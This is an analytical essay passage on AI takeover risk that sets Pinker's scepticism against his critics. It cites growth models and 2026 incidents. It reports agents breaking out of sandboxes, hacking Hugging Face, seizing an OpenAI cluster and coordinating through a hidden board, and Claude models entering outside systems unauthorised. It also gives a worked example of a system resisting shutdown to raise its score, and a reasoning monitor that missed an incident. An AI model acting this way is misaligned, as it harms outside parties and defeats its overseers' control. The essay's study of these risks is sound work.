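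Christiano's proxies would be more like social media, because a police force that creates a false sense of security gets the same good figures as one that reduces crime. Carlier and Davidson report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people seem to have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This history is good evidence that societies can cope with imperfect measures, at least while people can still check them against something else.

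Fixing faults can also hide how many remain. Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems have the same dangerous tendency and a test exposes 8 of them. If developers scrap those 8, the proportion of dangerous systems falls from 10% to about 2% (2 of 92). This makes everyone safer, but the remaining systems all have clean records, and nobody has had a frightening accident to learn from. If developers instead retrain the 8 until they pass, some may learn only to recognise the test. More than 2 dangerous systems would then remain, all with clean records.

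Even when people notice a fault, competition may discourage them from acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have raced to cut corners on safety before, in the American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, and that regulation can end such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They see no straightforward reason to expect a similar race between countries over civilian AI, because accidents would mainly hurt the country that allowed them, as with nuclear power.

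This argument fails if the damage spreads to others. Suppose a country gains 10 by handing a task to an AI system, but doing so carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which each of 100 countries loses 100. The country's own expected loss is only 1, so it goes ahead, even though the expected loss across all the countries is 100. Carlier and Davidson suspect that economic models would show principals taking risks like this under enough competitive pressure, perhaps in a war.

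Dependence on AI could make it even harder to turn back. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then "you don't have any other options", and that the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business. But they also say that requiring a person to approve every decision usually leads that person to approve without real scrutiny, or lets a less safe competitor win. Businesses have good reason to avoid AI that fails visibly, but much less reason to avoid AI that works well and that they depend on.

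### How much time there would be

Progress could be very fast even without a runaway loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly technology would advance in the decade after AI matched the total research effort of humans. Its conservative scenario assumes no *software feedback loop*, meaning recursive self-improvement through software alone, and no more growth in the computing power used for training. Software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power available to run AI doubles, so research effort multiplies by five each year, or by about ten million over the decade.

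To work out how much effort would produce a century of progress in ten years, they use a standard kind of economic model. If A is the level of technology and S is research effort, then

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4,

where α is a constant. The first exponent allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the second for new ideas becoming harder to find. For technology to advance ten times as fast, S must first increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, it must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times what it was at the start, which is close to one doubling a year. The conservative scenario has far more effort than this, and the model converts it into over 300 years of progress.

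But the model covers only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept Pinker's argument that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow research down, but still expect a century of progress in less than a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that getting people to use an invention is a separate step from inventing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use terms differently from Pinker, calling the whole acceleration an "intelligence explosion" even without the software loop. Anyone who uses the term that way should count this scenario under the first risk in the formula, but ruling out foom in Pinker's sense doesn't rule out the scenario.

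If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis, sped up tenfold, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that gradual change can be dangerous, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but unsafe to ski down.

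### Whether a designed system would want power

Pinker's remaining objection is that a designed system need not want power. If none did, Christiano's revolt wouldn't happen even in a society that had become careless and dependent. (People could still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, since that doesn't require AI systems to want anything.)

His critics answer that training is itself a process of selection, in which designers choose how a system is scored but not the motives it develops. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent trained on a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race, but it learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of heading for the finish line.

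The boat example shows that designers' intentions don't determine what a trained system will do, but not that trained systems will seek power, since the boat collected points and threatened nobody. Selection also doesn't always produce ambition, as people have largely succeeded in breeding dogs to be friendly and obedient.

The critics therefore also need to argue that power is useful for many goals. Suppose a system scores one point for each day it runs, and each day there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off. On average it will run for 10 days. If it finds a way to halve that chance, it will run for 20 days on average and double its average score. Resisting its owners would then raise its score, even though nobody rewarded it for resistance itself. This works only if the score covers a long period and the system can discover how to interfere with its owners without being caught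 and corrected. If training scored each day's work separately, the system would gain nothing by staying on.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a system to maximise a single score over a long period is especially likely to cause misalignment. They think agents trained this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations, and they recommend research into other methods. Their prediction about how well such agents will work could be wrong.

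The critics do show that an AI system can be designed and still be harmful. Their argument can't establish how often training produces systems that seek power, or whether further training removes that tendency or only teaches the systems to hide it. Answering those questions requires experiments on real systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

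## What AI systems had done by late 2026

Pinker wrote in 2018 that there were "no signs of foom" and that no AI program had made a move to take over its laboratory or enslave its programmers. Both statements were fair at the time. In July 2026, AI agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research computing, though their aim was not to gain power over people. In November an outside evaluator estimated that one company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

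### The agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its agents behaved during a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, and OpenAI meant them to work alone and without the internet. They found ways to get online, and they turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board.

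OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers.

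METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to investigate with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the team spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated.

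So Pinker's statement about laboratories is no longer true, at least literally. His view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate holds up better, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Many already had the right answer, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

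The incident also supports the claim by Pinker's critics that power is useful for many goals. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected passwords, information and access for the group. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the systems around a task had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had reinforced these attempts. Selection had produced behaviour that the designers didn't choose. The incident still falls short of Christiano's influence-seeking system, which behaves well until a revolt can succeed, because these agents misbehaved at once and wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

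People noticed parts of the problem well before they understood it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On 4 July the agents' activity made the internal system fail, so the security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the board. The leaders who oversaw that response didn't know about the board or what it meant. By 8 July the agents had set the board up again. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the full extent of what had happened, and the company quarantined the main model and delayed training runs.

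OpenAI found and fixed the fault, as Pinker would expect, and it reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. But the July repair failed within days because the engineers thought they were closing a security hole and didn't realise that a group of agents would look for another.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Christiano had worried that people who were good at stopping small failures might never get a medium-sized one to warn them, but they have now had one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June had already found it plausible that agents inside AI companies were able and inclined to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which they would operate on their own without people knowing.

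### Claude in other organisations' systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises that the same partner had built. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret from a target machine. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did.

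When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by being willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To test whether the model really believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic reran it from points partway through the episode with the evidence altered. When there were signs that the setting was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly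 changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise network. Pinker had called it self-refuting to imagine a machine brilliant enough to be dangerous that still makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. Opus 4.7 is far less capable than the omnipotent machine in his example, but it could break into a company, and it never checked whether anyone wanted it to. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests carelessness more than hostility.

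Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is good evidence that these incidents were not attempts at takeover. Less reassuringly, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the episode, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has drawn the wrong lesson from this kind of news. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the idea that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He does think AI agents carry real risks, and wants the debate to focus on near-term ones, such as cybersecurity.

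The incidents fit that view quite well. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic ran its exercises without the protections it ships with its products. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. A sceptic can reasonably say that these were reckless tools in badly configured tests, and that people found the failures and kept or regained control.

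The failures took a while to find, even though the models weren't hiding anything. Anthropic discovered the January incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, because its original search of 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant ones. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### Whether corrections have worked

Anthropic has since tested newer models in simulated exercises based on the incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%.

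This is the kind of improvement that Pinker's account of engineering predicts. It is also a reminder of how low an error rate has to be when a system runs many times. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in four runs of a newer model is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, nearly as high as for a single run of Mythos 5. (The exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.)

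In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An experiment like this can show that a known fault has become rarer in a test, but not how the same models would behave if they believed the consequences were real, and a takeover would depend on that behaviour.

Anthropic also found that more alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as its makers intend, reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training. The model couldn't have learned the answers to that evaluation, so this is some evidence that good conduct carries over to new situations. It is weaker evidence about a system that is only pretending to be aligned, because such a system could also behave well on an unfamiliar test if it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic didn't find a definitive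 cause of the biased reasoning, which makes it harder to know whether the training has removed it.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Christiano had warned that people would come to depend on AI to inspect AI, and in this case the monitor accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic could not establish that either system intended to deceive.

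Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never run a test that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. It has now added one, much as engineers have made factories and transport safer by learning from accidents.

### Acceleration and a runaway process

Pinker's statement about foom is harder to check, because progress can speed up without running away. METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart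 with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But growth with a constant doubling time, however short, is not runaway growth, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't equally difficult at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

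AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This unevenness fits Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of gadgets, but it could also mean that companies have found some skills easier to train than others.

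Ramez Naam, whose point about chip factories Pinker used in 2018, now disputes the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the length of real tasks also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or about 20 months, to close. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

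The most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

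Estimates of the acceleration range widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check how much of the acceleration AI caused. There are certainly other causes, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

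Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only the software side speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computer experiments. If they matter equally, then

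speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiments),

and without extra experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Cotra finds this alarming and warns that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation partly supports Pinker and Naam. On these assumptions, researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, because the experiments haven't sped up with them.

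Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder. Suppose each round of improvement makes research 50% faster. If each improvement takes 30% more work than the last, each round takes 87% as long as the one before (1.3/1.5), and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes 80% more work, each round takes 120% as long (1.8/1.5), and progress slows down. AI speeds up research in both cases, so observing a speed-up isn't enough to tell which one applies.

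The METR report made Davidson much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The doubling at Anthropic counts against the view that extra research labour achieves little unless computing power speeds up too, but a shortage of computing power could hold progress back later.

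The AI Futures Project is more confident of an explosion, and expects AI to match the staff of an AI laboratory in 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which AI nearly automates all of the company's research by the end of 2027. Naam's figures suggest that such extrapolations overestimate AI's progress in real work. However, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

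Companies try to prepare for this by setting thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors in November that it might meet this threshold very soon, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

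Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even without a runaway process. At OpenAI, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that exposed the full incident. If progress were three times faster, a delay that long would allow about five months' worth of AI progress at the original pace.
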